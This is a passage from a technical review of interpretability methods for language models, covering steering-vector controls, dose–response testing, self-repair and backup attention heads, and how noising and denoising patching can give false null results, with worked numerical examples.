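| The activation itself, scaled | Whether greater length has it, with no change of direction |
| A vector for deduction | Whether a vector for another kind of reasoning has it |
| A vector for restating the problem | Whether a vector for the opening of a trace has it |

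The backtracking vector clearly beat all five. Ward and colleagues graph the comparison without giving the values. They report that noise alone noticeably raised the share of "Wait" while the text stayed coherent. In a shorter summary, they call this effect small compared with the vector's.

They don't explain the effect of noise. Noise may cause small errors, and the model, trained to correct itself, may backtrack to correct them. The backtracking would then be genuine, but the conclusion that the added direction encodes it would be a false positive. Without a noise control, a researcher who finds a slight increase in "Wait" can't tell whether the direction encodes backtracking or the model is correcting errors that the intervention caused.

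Counting keywords to measure backtracking also introduces errors. Ward and colleagues compared the sentences flagged by keyword with GPT-4o's labels. By those labels, 63% of the flagged sentences were backtracking when the model was not steered, and only 48% were at a steering strength of 12. When Ward and colleagues read flagged sentences themselves, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking. GPT-4o sometimes labelled backtracking as uncertainty, and Venhoff and colleagues also report errors in its labels. Steered text can be so odd that any label is doubtful. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, the model repeatedly reconsiders whether 1011 is prime and at one point writes that 1011 is 1+1+1.

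### A vector that contains the answer

Steering can also raise accuracy without improving the reasoning. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to reason in writing before deciding whether one statement entailed or contradicted another. The model always answered "entailment", so it was right that "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", but wrong that "Alice is married to Bob" entails "Alice is married to Alice".

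A steering vector built from the difference between successes and failures at layer 13 of 16 raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when applied only to the contradiction problems. When applied to entailment problems, which the model had solved 99.6% of the time, it lowered accuracy to 40.4%. The model wrongly answered "contradiction" on 298 of these 500 problems.

The training data could not distinguish good reasoning from a preferred label, because the successes were all entailment problems and the failures were nearly all contradictions. Late in the network, such a vector can act almost directly on the output. If $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last activation into logits, adding $v$ at strength $\alpha$ changes the logits by roughly

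$$\Delta z = \alpha\, v\, W_U$$

If $v$ points from one label to the other, this raises one answer's score by a fixed amount, whatever the question. Yuan and Vlachos got the same accuracies on three other reasoning datasets by adding a constant to the label's logit. Their description probably has a sign error, because successes minus failures should point towards "entailment", yet adding the vector produced "contradiction".

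They also varied when they added the vector. Adding it only while the model wrote its reasoning fixed none of the contradiction problems, but adding it only at the final label fixed all of them. This is good evidence that the improvement bypassed the trace, but not that the trace plays no role in the model's answers, because later tokens could attend to a change at layer 13 only in the last three layers.

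The results for different steering strengths are less clear. Yuan and Vlachos state in the text that no strength restores accuracy on the contradiction problems without ruining it on the entailment problems. But their table lists perfect accuracy on the full dataset at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and a drop to 68.3% only at 1.5, the strength they chose. Even if the table is right, it doesn't show that steering repaired the reasoning. Adding a small fixed bonus to the model's score for "contradiction" would also give perfect accuracy if the model already favoured "entailment" less strongly on the contradiction problems than on the entailment problems.

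Random vectors didn't expose the problem, because Gaussian vectors and perpendicular vectors of the same length left the answers unchanged. But a vector built after shuffling the success and failure labels also turned every "entailment" into "contradiction". Shuffling should make the two averages nearly equal, but a small difference remains by chance, probably along the directions in which the activations vary most, and rescaling enlarges it. If the label lies along one of those directions, a shuffled vector can affect the answers as strongly as the original.

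The same confound could arise in the pens example if the question were "Does Tom have more than ten pens?" and most of the well-reasoned traces ended in "yes". A vector meant to capture good reasoning might then push the model toward answering "yes" instead. Applying the vector to problems the model already solves, including many where the answer is "no", would reveal this.

*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* reports that steering restored the monitorability of traces at rates of up to 46%, with side effects below 5%. A similar test would help here. The side-effect figure is most informative if it includes traces that were already faithful, because the steering vector could add a false admission to them.

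### A change in length

Adding a vector usually changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate the two. Let $r$ be the activation's length (its norm), $s$ a steering direction of length one, and $c$ the cosine of the angle between them. After adding $\alpha s$, the new length and cosine are

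$$r' = \sqrt{r^2 + 2\alpha r c + \alpha^2}, \qquad c' = \frac{rc + \alpha}{r'}$$

With $\alpha = 10$, an activation of length 10 perpendicular to $s$ grows to length 14.1, and its cosine with $s$ rises from 0 to 0.71. A perpendicular activation of length 30 grows only to 31.6, and its cosine reaches only 0.32. The same $\alpha$ therefore turns some tokens' activations much further than others.

Across seven models and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, Aparin and Gaintseva found that classifiers could recognize these concepts about as well from an activation's direction alone as from the full activation, but did little better than chance from its length alone. Length still affected the quality of the text. At their strongest setting, a target cosine of 0.7, the model predicted ordinary text best when the activation was 20% longer than before steering. Keeping the original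 length could make perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, up to 1.8 times as high.

None of this involved reasoning traces, but the architecture suggests that activation length could matter there too. Llama and Qwen models rescale the residual stream before each layer, so a longer activation doesn't give the next layer a stronger input. But each later layer still adds an output of about the usual size, which is a smaller share of the longer vector. A steering vector might therefore disrupt reasoning by weakening the contributions of later layers, and a researcher might mistakenly attribute the effect to the vector's direction.

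Two controls help test whether a steering effect comes from lengthening the activation rather than changing its direction. The first lengthens the activation by the same factor as steering does but keeps its direction, as in Ward and colleagues' self-amplification baseline. The second adds the vector and then restores the activation's original length. If the effect persists under the second control and the first produces nothing similar, the added length probably isn't the cause. At high strengths, though, restoring the length may itself damage the text, so a loss of the effect is harder to interpret.

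A random vector of the same length as the steering vector is still an imperfect control, because the two can change the activation's length by different amounts. If a steering vector of length 10 has a cosine of 0.3 with an activation of length 10, their sum has a length of 16.1. A random vector of length 10 will be nearly perpendicular to the activation, so that sum will have a length of about 14.1. A close control has to match the final length as well as the length of the added vector.

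### Weak, strong and inconsistent effects

An experiment that steers at the wrong strength can easily miss a real effect. Ward and colleagues tested vectors built from tokens at different distances before the backtracking sentence. The table gives the percentage of words that were "wait" or "hmm".

| Strength | 12 tokens before | 4 tokens before | At the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
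| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 14.8 | 8.1 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 34.0 | 16.8 | 11.5 |
| 12 | 52.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| 15 | 19.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

A researcher who tried only a strength of 2 would find almost no effect. At 10, the vector from 4 tokens before raised the share of words like "wait" and "hmm" to 24 times the normal level, but at 15 it appears to suppress backtracking. The highest figure in the table isn't a useful measure of reasoning, because a trace in which every second word is "wait" or "hmm" contains little reasoning.

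*The Value Axis* summarizes steering by fitting a straight line to each benchmark measure and reporting its slope. A slope describes a steady trend well but would hide much of the pattern here. A line through the first column predicts 29% at a strength of 12 and 38% at 15, but the actual figures are 52% and 19%.

An average over problems can also hide effects. If a vector raises the logit difference by 2 on half the problems and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the mean effect is zero. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes earlier evidence that steering can have no effect or the opposite effect on individual examples even when it works on average. In the paper's own experiments with Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences between positive and negative examples pointed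 in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the vector.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found the same in six newer models. They compared the squared distance between the two means with the spread within each set:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}$$

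The covariance matrices $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ describe the spread, and the trace adds up the variance over all dimensions. Steerability here is the slope of the logit difference between two answers against the steering strength. It correlated with this signal-to-noise ratio at 0.69 to 0.82 across the models. In artificial data with a known true direction, the difference of means usually recovered that direction well when the ratio was high.

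A researcher can calculate the ratio for a backtracking vector before steering with it. If the ratio is low, a null result may mean only that the vector points in the wrong direction. However, both studies used multiple-choice questions without reasoning traces, and their evidence is correlational.

### When the model recovers

A steered model may also drift off topic and then return to the question. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics by adding one sparse autoencoder direction at every generated token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate a probability but began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation, although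 a stray reference to optics remained.

Claude 4.5 Haiku divided each response into attempts and scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8% of all responses the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models restarted and improved in under 1% of cases. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

The model can recover without detecting the steering itself. McKenzie and colleagues took responses in which the steered model had recovered and gave their off-topic openings to the same model without steering, as if it had just written them. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in matching steered runs. It also improved in about 95% of its restarts, compared with about 50% under steering. Reading the off-topic text could therefore trigger a restart on its own, much as an edited step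 in a trace can prompt a correction, and the steering made recovery harder.

They suspect that something more helps the model stay on topic afterwards. In 447 successful recoveries, the text after the restart scored 54.5 for relevance. When the model instead continued from an equally long on-topic passage under the same steering, its text scored 30.4, and without such a passage it scored 8.7. But the recoveries were selected because the later attempt had improved, and the comparison text was not, so some of the gap between 54.5 and 30.4 may come from this selection.

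Better evidence for some internal contribution comes from setting 26 features associated with on-topic and off-topic text to zero, which reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%. Zeroing comparable random features did not reduce successful recoveries. The on-topic and off-topic features may only help the model judge whether its text fits the question, so the result doesn't require a mechanism for detecting steering.

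The scoring counts only restarts that the model announces. A smaller model that drifts back to the question without saying so is scored as not recovering, so the gap between the models may partly reflect how they write. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader scoring method that included gradual shifts, but the examples it scored highest averaged 8.2, compared with 3.3 from human readers, and they did not use it for their results.

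If a model announces that it is recovering only 3.8% of the time, these recoveries would hide only a small part of a large steering effect. But the rate depends heavily on the prompt. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the subject if it noticed it was drifting, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. A prompt that asks a model to check its reasoning could have a similar effect. Recovery may also be more common in reasoning models, which Llama-3.3-70B is not, because models trained to write long traces often backtrack even without steering. That would also make it harder to tell which corrections the steering had caused.

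### Testing one step at several doses

A dose–response test can avoid some of these problems if the researcher steers only at the step in question. In the pens example, the vector could be the average activation at the last digit of the product when the product is 8, minus the average when it is 6. The researcher does not rescale the vector, so a dose of 1 equals the difference between the two averages. She adds it only at the "6", at layer 8, in doses from 0.25 to 4, and records the probability that the next step begins with "8" instead of "6".

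The number of pens at home should vary across the problems used to build the vector. If it were fixed, a product of 8 would always go with a final answer of 13, and a product of 6 with 11, so the vector might carry the final answer as well as the product.

For comparison, the researcher repeats the test with random vectors that produce similar changes in length. Purely random directions may be too weak a control, since the model may hardly respond to most of them. The researcher can instead split the traces randomly in half and subtract one half's average activation from the other's, which gives vectors closer to how activations naturally vary. With 19 such vectors, if the real one is no different from the others, it has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest effect by luck.

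Suppose the probability of "8" rises steadily and passes that of "6" at a dose of about 1, while none of the random vectors has a similar effect. This would be good evidence that later computation can read the product from that position, and that a change of natural size is enough to alter the next step. If the switch happens only at a dose of 4, the evidence is much weaker, because the activation is probably far outside its usual range.

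Even a clean curve shows only what the model does when someone adds the vector. In an ordinary run, the model may take the product from the question, or from the written 6 through the layers below the intervention. Ward and colleagues' vector reliably produced backtracking when they added it, but its strength in unsteered traces did not correlate well with backtracking. A smooth curve also can't rule out that the added vector acts through a pathway that ordinary runs never use.

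A flat curve also has several possible explanations. The vector may be inaccurate, later tokens may use the product from a layer before 8, or the model may follow the written 6 when the text and the activation disagree. The researcher can check the first by patching in the whole activation from a trace with 8, and the second by repeating the test at earlier layers. If she had added the vector at every token instead, neither a rise nor a flat curve would show much about the "6", because the vector would also affect the choice of what to add next, the addition itself and the final answer.

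## Components that take over when one is removed

The steered models that McKenzie and colleagues studied sometimes recovered visibly in their written output. A model can also recover within a single forward pass, the run through its layers that produces the next token, without any sign of it in the text. When a researcher removes a component that supports the answer, later components can adjust their output so that the answer barely changes. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can produce a false null.

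Almost all the evidence comes from short prompts without reasoning traces, and from removing attention heads or whole layers instead of reasoning steps.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's logit. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers recompute their outputs.

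McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. It should be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of their usual input. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

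Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also responded by lowering it less when an attention layer promoting that token was removed. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. At layer 23 of 32, the attention layer's direct effect on a prompt explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response, and nearly all of that response came from the MLPs.

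The repair was incomplete and did not extend to the early layers, where ablation did a lot of damage even though the direct effects were close to zero. Some researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model, causes this kind of repair, but this model was trained without it.

### Single heads, rescaling and erasure

Removing a whole layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one attention head at a time. They used ordinary text from The Pile, a large training dataset, and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. With $\Delta$ for the change after the ablation, they define

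$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where DE is the direct effect on the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 to that token's logit, and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Self-repair has been found in several model families, mainly in later layers, but the amount varies greatly. For the same head, some tokens showed hardly any repair, while on others the logit ended up higher than before the ablation. Finding no effect from ablating a head on a handful of prompts is therefore weak evidence about that head's role.

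Some of the repair involves no other component. Before a model converts the final residual stream into logits, a normalization step (LayerNorm, or RMSNorm in Llama and Qwen models) divides it by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head that pointed the same way as the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so $S$ falls to $S'$ and every remaining contribution counts for more. For a head with no later layers to respond,

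$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in length therefore offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

The choice of baseline also affects the ratio. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resampled activations, 99% with means and 100% with zeros. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling contributes about 30% on average, but they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, and they treat the figure as a rough indication. They also describe it as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and of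 the self-repair in another.

Rescaling at the final normalization multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can't change which token ranks highest. It can therefore affect a measured drop in the answer's logit, but not a test of whether the answer flips.

Another mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later neuron, reacting to the head, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the strongest repairing neuron in the last layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved change from prompt to prompt, which makes it hard to identify them once and then control for them. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest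 on more than 16% of tokens.

### Later measurements

Chinchilla 70B is the largest model with relevant data. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how it picks a letter in multiple-choice questions. The two components with the highest direct effects had much lower total effects, as self-repair would cause. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for the difference, and they only suspected that backup behaviour was distorting some of their other patching results.

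*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a preprint from the company Lexsi Labs, covers four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked the models whether simple factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They varied the core's signal by a dose $\lambda$. A dose of 1 leaves the core alone, 0 sets it midway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite version. They then measured how much another unit $r$, such as a later neuron, contributed to the original verdict:

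$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A unit that works against the core has a negative slope $\gamma_r$, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Of the 81 units they tested downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. That proportion is weak evidence about models in general, because the researchers chose units whose weights obviously promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

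They conclude that the counterweight already opposes the core in the intact model, and that this opposition weakens in proportion when an ablation reduces the core's signal, so nothing switches on afterward. If they are right, ablation can be less misleading than it looks. The numbers in this invented example are contributions to the answer's logit.

| | Core | Other unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
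| Counterweight, intact | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Counterweight, core removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup, core removed | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With the counterweight, removing the core lowers the total by 2, which is the right answer because the core's presence causes both the 3 and the −1. The direct effect of 3 overstates the core's importance. With the backup, removing the core lowers the total by only 1, although the core supplied all the support in the intact run, so only this case risks a false null.

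A straight line with a negative slope doesn't distinguish a counterweight, which opposes the verdict in the intact model, from a unit that contributes nothing at a dose of 1 and steadily more as the dose falls. Both fit the formula equally well. The units that Ahmad and colleagues feature are counterweights by this definition. However, the result covers only one true/false task at a single token, and it leaves open what happens when a model generates text.

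They also attribute at most 4.5% of the response to rescaling, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two figures are shares of different quantities. Removing a head's output also usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's value with the one from an opposite statement doesn't necessarily do so.

Their dose scale also shows how arbitrary zero ablation can be. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes twice as far past the midpoint as a full swap, and a dose of +2 on the false statement, which strengthens the original signal.

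Some mechanisms have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no strong compact backup for the circuit, or set of connected components, that distinguishes living from non-living things, although the search made after removing the circuit could have missed a more diffuse one. Rushing and Nanda also observe informally that other components don't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that do basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token.

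### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, on two-name sentences like those Li and Janson used. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's logit for "Mary" exceeds its logit for "John" by 2.57. Removing all three name movers lowers this margin by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

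A researcher who removed only the name movers, or only the backups, might conclude that the removed components hardly matter. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, gradients and zero effect in the intact model. No score built from these measurements can tell them apart until someone removes the component that the backup replaces.

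### Noising and denoising measure different things

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly how noising and denoising differ. Let $a$ be the clean input, $a'$ the corrupted input and $M$ the component under test. $Y(a)$ is the output on the clean input, such as the answer's logit difference, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output on the clean input when $M$'s activation is replaced with its activation from the corrupted input.

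Noising measures the natural indirect effect, or NIE, which is how much the output falls when only $M$ is corrupted:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, or PIE, which is how much the output rises when only $M$ is clean:

$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

The difference between them is the interaction, INT. It measures how much the effect of $M$ depends on whether the rest of the model has the clean or the corrupted input:

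$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

It follows that NIE = PIE + INT. A noising experiment thus always includes the interaction, whether or not the researcher wants it.

Suppose $M$ and another component can each supply what the model needs to answer correctly, and the output is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The clean run gives 1. Noising $M$ leaves the output at 1 because the other component is still intact, so the NIE is $1 - 1 = 0$. In the corrupted run both components are corrupted and the output is 0, but restoring $M$ alone brings it back to 1, so the PIE is $1 - 0 = 1$. The interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. Noising $M$ therefore shows no effect, even though $M$ can produce the right answer on its own.

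If the output requires both sources, corrupting $M$ alone takes it from 1 to 0, so the NIE is $1 - 0 = 1$. Restoring $M$ alone leaves the output at 0 because the other source is still missing, so the PIE is $0 - 0 = 0$, and here denoising gives the false null. The interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$.

| | Clean run | $M$ corrupted | Only $M$ clean | Corrupted run | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
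| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Each adds half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only when the contributions simply add up, as in the last row, do both directions give the same answer.

Real heads come close to the extremes. In GPT-2 small, the strongest name mover has a PIE of 2.58 and an interaction of −2.28, which leaves an NIE of 0.29. Another name mover has a PIE of 1.09 but an NIE of −0.47, so it appears to make the model worse when measured by noising. An induction head, one of a group that helps the model detect the repeated name, is at the other extreme, with a PIE of 0.02 and an NIE of 1.08.

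### Why closer prompts give smaller interactions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by NIE and by PIE on several tasks and correlated the two rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the two-name sentences, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when the corrupted prompt used three different names, so that no name appeared twice. With three different names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was only 0.15. The lowest correlation was 0.10, in GPT-2 XL on a task where the model must complete a year with a later one.

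They also prove a bound that explains much of this pattern. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that goes around it at that point in the model. If $\Psi$ is the function from the residual stream there to the measured output, then

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \, \max_{z} \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi(z) \rVert$$

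The last factor is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ over the region between the clean and corrupted states. The interaction is small if the patch moves the component only slightly, if the rest of the model hardly changes, or if the later computation is nearly linear between the two states.

The simplest case is an output that is the product of two sources, $Y = m \times b$, both equal to 1 in the clean run. If the corrupted input lowers each source to 0.9, the NIE is $1 - 0.9 = 0.10$, the PIE is $0.9 - 0.81 = 0.09$ and the interaction is 0.01. If it lowers both to 0, a change ten times as large, the NIE is 1, the PIE is 0 and the interaction is 1, which is a hundred times as large.

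Very similar prompts can hide an interaction that the researcher needs to find. They make the two measures agree partly by keeping some of the mechanism out of both. For example, a corrupted prompt with swapped names still contains a repeated name, so heads that detect the repetition have the same information in both runs. Noising would then leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, the size of the known circuit. When the corrupted prompt has three different names, one of these heads ranks second.

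### Removing several components together

One remedy for backups is to remove them along with the component they replace. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from the year-completion task in GPT-2 small. Ablating one early MLP layer lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about 24% more than the sum of the two separate effects, which indicates that the layers partly compensate for each other.

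Such tests quickly become too numerous to run. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ groups of any size. The 336 heads in Dura and colleagues' model make 56,280 pairs, not counting the choice of token positions to patch. The weak effects of single heads in that model do not prove that the heads back one another up, because each may just make a small contribution.

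Gong and colleagues reduce the cost by starting from a set of components already known to matter. They remove this set, measure the effect of removing each other component as well, and subtract the effect that component had in the intact model:

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after the set}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output. The growth score takes two measurements for each candidate plus two shared ones, or 284 for the remaining 141 heads in GPT-2 small. Its ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. But someone has to supply the starting set, and starting from other groups of three heads that did similar damage lowered the AUROC to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Across four kinds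 of mechanism, the growth score's average correlation with directly measured repair was only 0.123, so its success on the well-known circuit may not be typical.

Joint ablation can also mislead because ablating a larger group of components can do less damage than ablating a smaller group within it. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, and corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push towards the wrong name, and corrupting them raises the logit difference by about 1.08. A small effect from a joint ablation therefore does not prove that everything in the group is unimportant.

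### Freezing the components that respond

A researcher can also prevent the repair by removing a component while holding later ones at their outputs from the intact run. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight known backups. Freezing the backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, which shows that they carry part of the repair. Yet their direct contribution had risen by 1.11, about twice as much. The freeze presumably set off responses elsewhere, so controlling for one set of backups may reveal another.

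Freezing everything after the removed component prevents later components from taking over, leaving only the direct effect. This is informative for a head at the last position but misleading for a reasoning step. Only attention moves information between token positions, so if a researcher patches the "6" in the pen problem and freezes all later attention outputs, the patch can't reach the next step. The experiment will then show no effect on that step, whatever the model normally does with the 6.

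Rushing and Nanda suggest a gentler option, which is to freeze only the normalization factors. When Gong and colleagues did this, their AUROC for finding backups rose from 0.941 to 0.983, because other heads responded less. Rushing and Nanda also recommend path patching, which changes what a component sends to chosen later components and leaves its other connections alone, but this works only if the researcher chooses the right paths. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares removing a group of heads entirely with cutting only their direct input to selected later heads. Full removal increased the contribution of the backup heads, but cutting the direct path left that contribution unchanged or slightly lower, so the backups were evidently responding to something that reached them indirectly.

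### Reporting both directions

Running both noising and denoising takes much less computation, since it needs only four outputs per component, two of which are the ordinary clean and corrupted runs. A component that looks unimportant in one direction and important in the other is an obvious candidate for further tests. But neither direction can correct for the other. Ranking by NIE moves four backup heads from places 4–12 down to 15–128, and ranking by PIE leaves eight of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name outside the top 26.

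You can't tell from the interaction which other component is responsible, either. Removing the name movers changed the effect of three of those four backup heads by at most 0.02, even though all four have a negative interaction, which might suggest that they stand in for the name movers. The NIE of a different backup head, whose interaction was small, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. You can only find this by removing the heads together.

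For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the PIE also varied across prompts by more than its own average, so the same head may be redundant on one prompt and essential on another.

### From a head to a reasoning step

None of these studies patched a step that the model itself had written. McGrath and colleagues list the role of sequence length as an open question, so we don't even know how much self-repair occurs in a long text.

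The interaction formula still applies to reasoning steps because it needs only the outputs of four runs, whatever $M$ is. For example, $M$ can be the residual stream at the "6" after layer 8. Information can then reach later tokens without passing through $M$, either from other positions, such as the 3 and the 2 in the question, or from the step in the first eight layers. If the model can recompute the product from the question, noising $M$ could give a null result for a step that the model normally uses. This is plausible, but it is inferred from experiments on attention heads.

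The bound carries over less well to generated text, because it applies to the next-token logits, which change smoothly with the activations. When the model generates a chain of thought, a tiny change in the logits can make it pick a different token, which can alter the text that follows and change the answer abruptly.

Counterfactual donors raise a further difficulty. In the case where either source suffices, the corrupted run lacks the information, but in the pen problem with 4 packs it contains different information, so the patched step contradicts the question. Suppose the model normally copies the written product but recalculates from the question whenever the two disagree. Let $Y$ be 1 if the next step begins with "6" and 0 if it begins with "8".

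| Question | Activation at the step | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 packs | From "6" | 1 |
| 3 packs | From "8" | 1 |
| 4 packs | From "6" | 0 |
| 4 packs | From "8" | 0 |

The NIE, the PIE and the interaction are all zero. Running both directions doesn't reveal that this null result is false, because neither run leaves the step as the only source. To make it the only source, the corrupted question would have to omit the number of packs, as the three-name prompts omit the repeated name. But a model that isn't given the number of packs wouldn't naturally write "4 × 2 = 8" or anything like it, so a natural donor trace is hard to find.

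The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe could also weaken a counterfactual patch. As the core's signal moves towards the opposite verdict, these units increasingly support the original one. If similar units respond to a written intermediate result, some of them would counteract the change from 11 to 13. No one has tested this on a reasoning trace.

Existing results for steps limit how much self-repair can be happening. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patches at layer 8 changed Qwen3-4B's answer to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases, so self-repair can account for at most the other 23.1% on those lookup problems. The problems use invented names, so the model can't recall the answers from training. Self-repair could hide more of a patch's effect on problems where it can.

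## Reasoning steps that duplicate one another

Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, but a written trace gives a model other ways to make up for a lost step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace in which a 7-billion-parameter model works out how many weeks a boy who has $100 and earns $16 a week must work to buy a $500 bicycle. The model calculates that he needs another $400, then repeats this in the next sentence and many times after that. It gets 400 ÷ 16 = 25 by adding 16 × 20 and 16 × 5, then checks the result with 16 × 10 and 16 × 15.

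Suppose a researcher disables the sentence in which the model first calculates the 400, and the answer is still 25. The model may have read the 400 in another sentence or subtracted 100 from 500 again. Either can produce a false null, because the model may normally use the disabled sentence. If the problem is easy enough, the model may instead have computed the answer before it wrote anything. The null may then be true, and the model may not have needed the rest of the trace either.

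### Disabling one step at a time

In an appendix on negative results, Nikankin and colleagues describe four ways of disabling a single reasoning step. They deleted it, replaced it with filler ("Let me think...") or with another model's paraphrase, or replaced its activations with an average. They computed this average by inserting the same sentence into ten unrelated traces. They left the rest of the trace unchanged and measured how often the model still gave the right answer. They tested five reasoning models of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters on maths problems.

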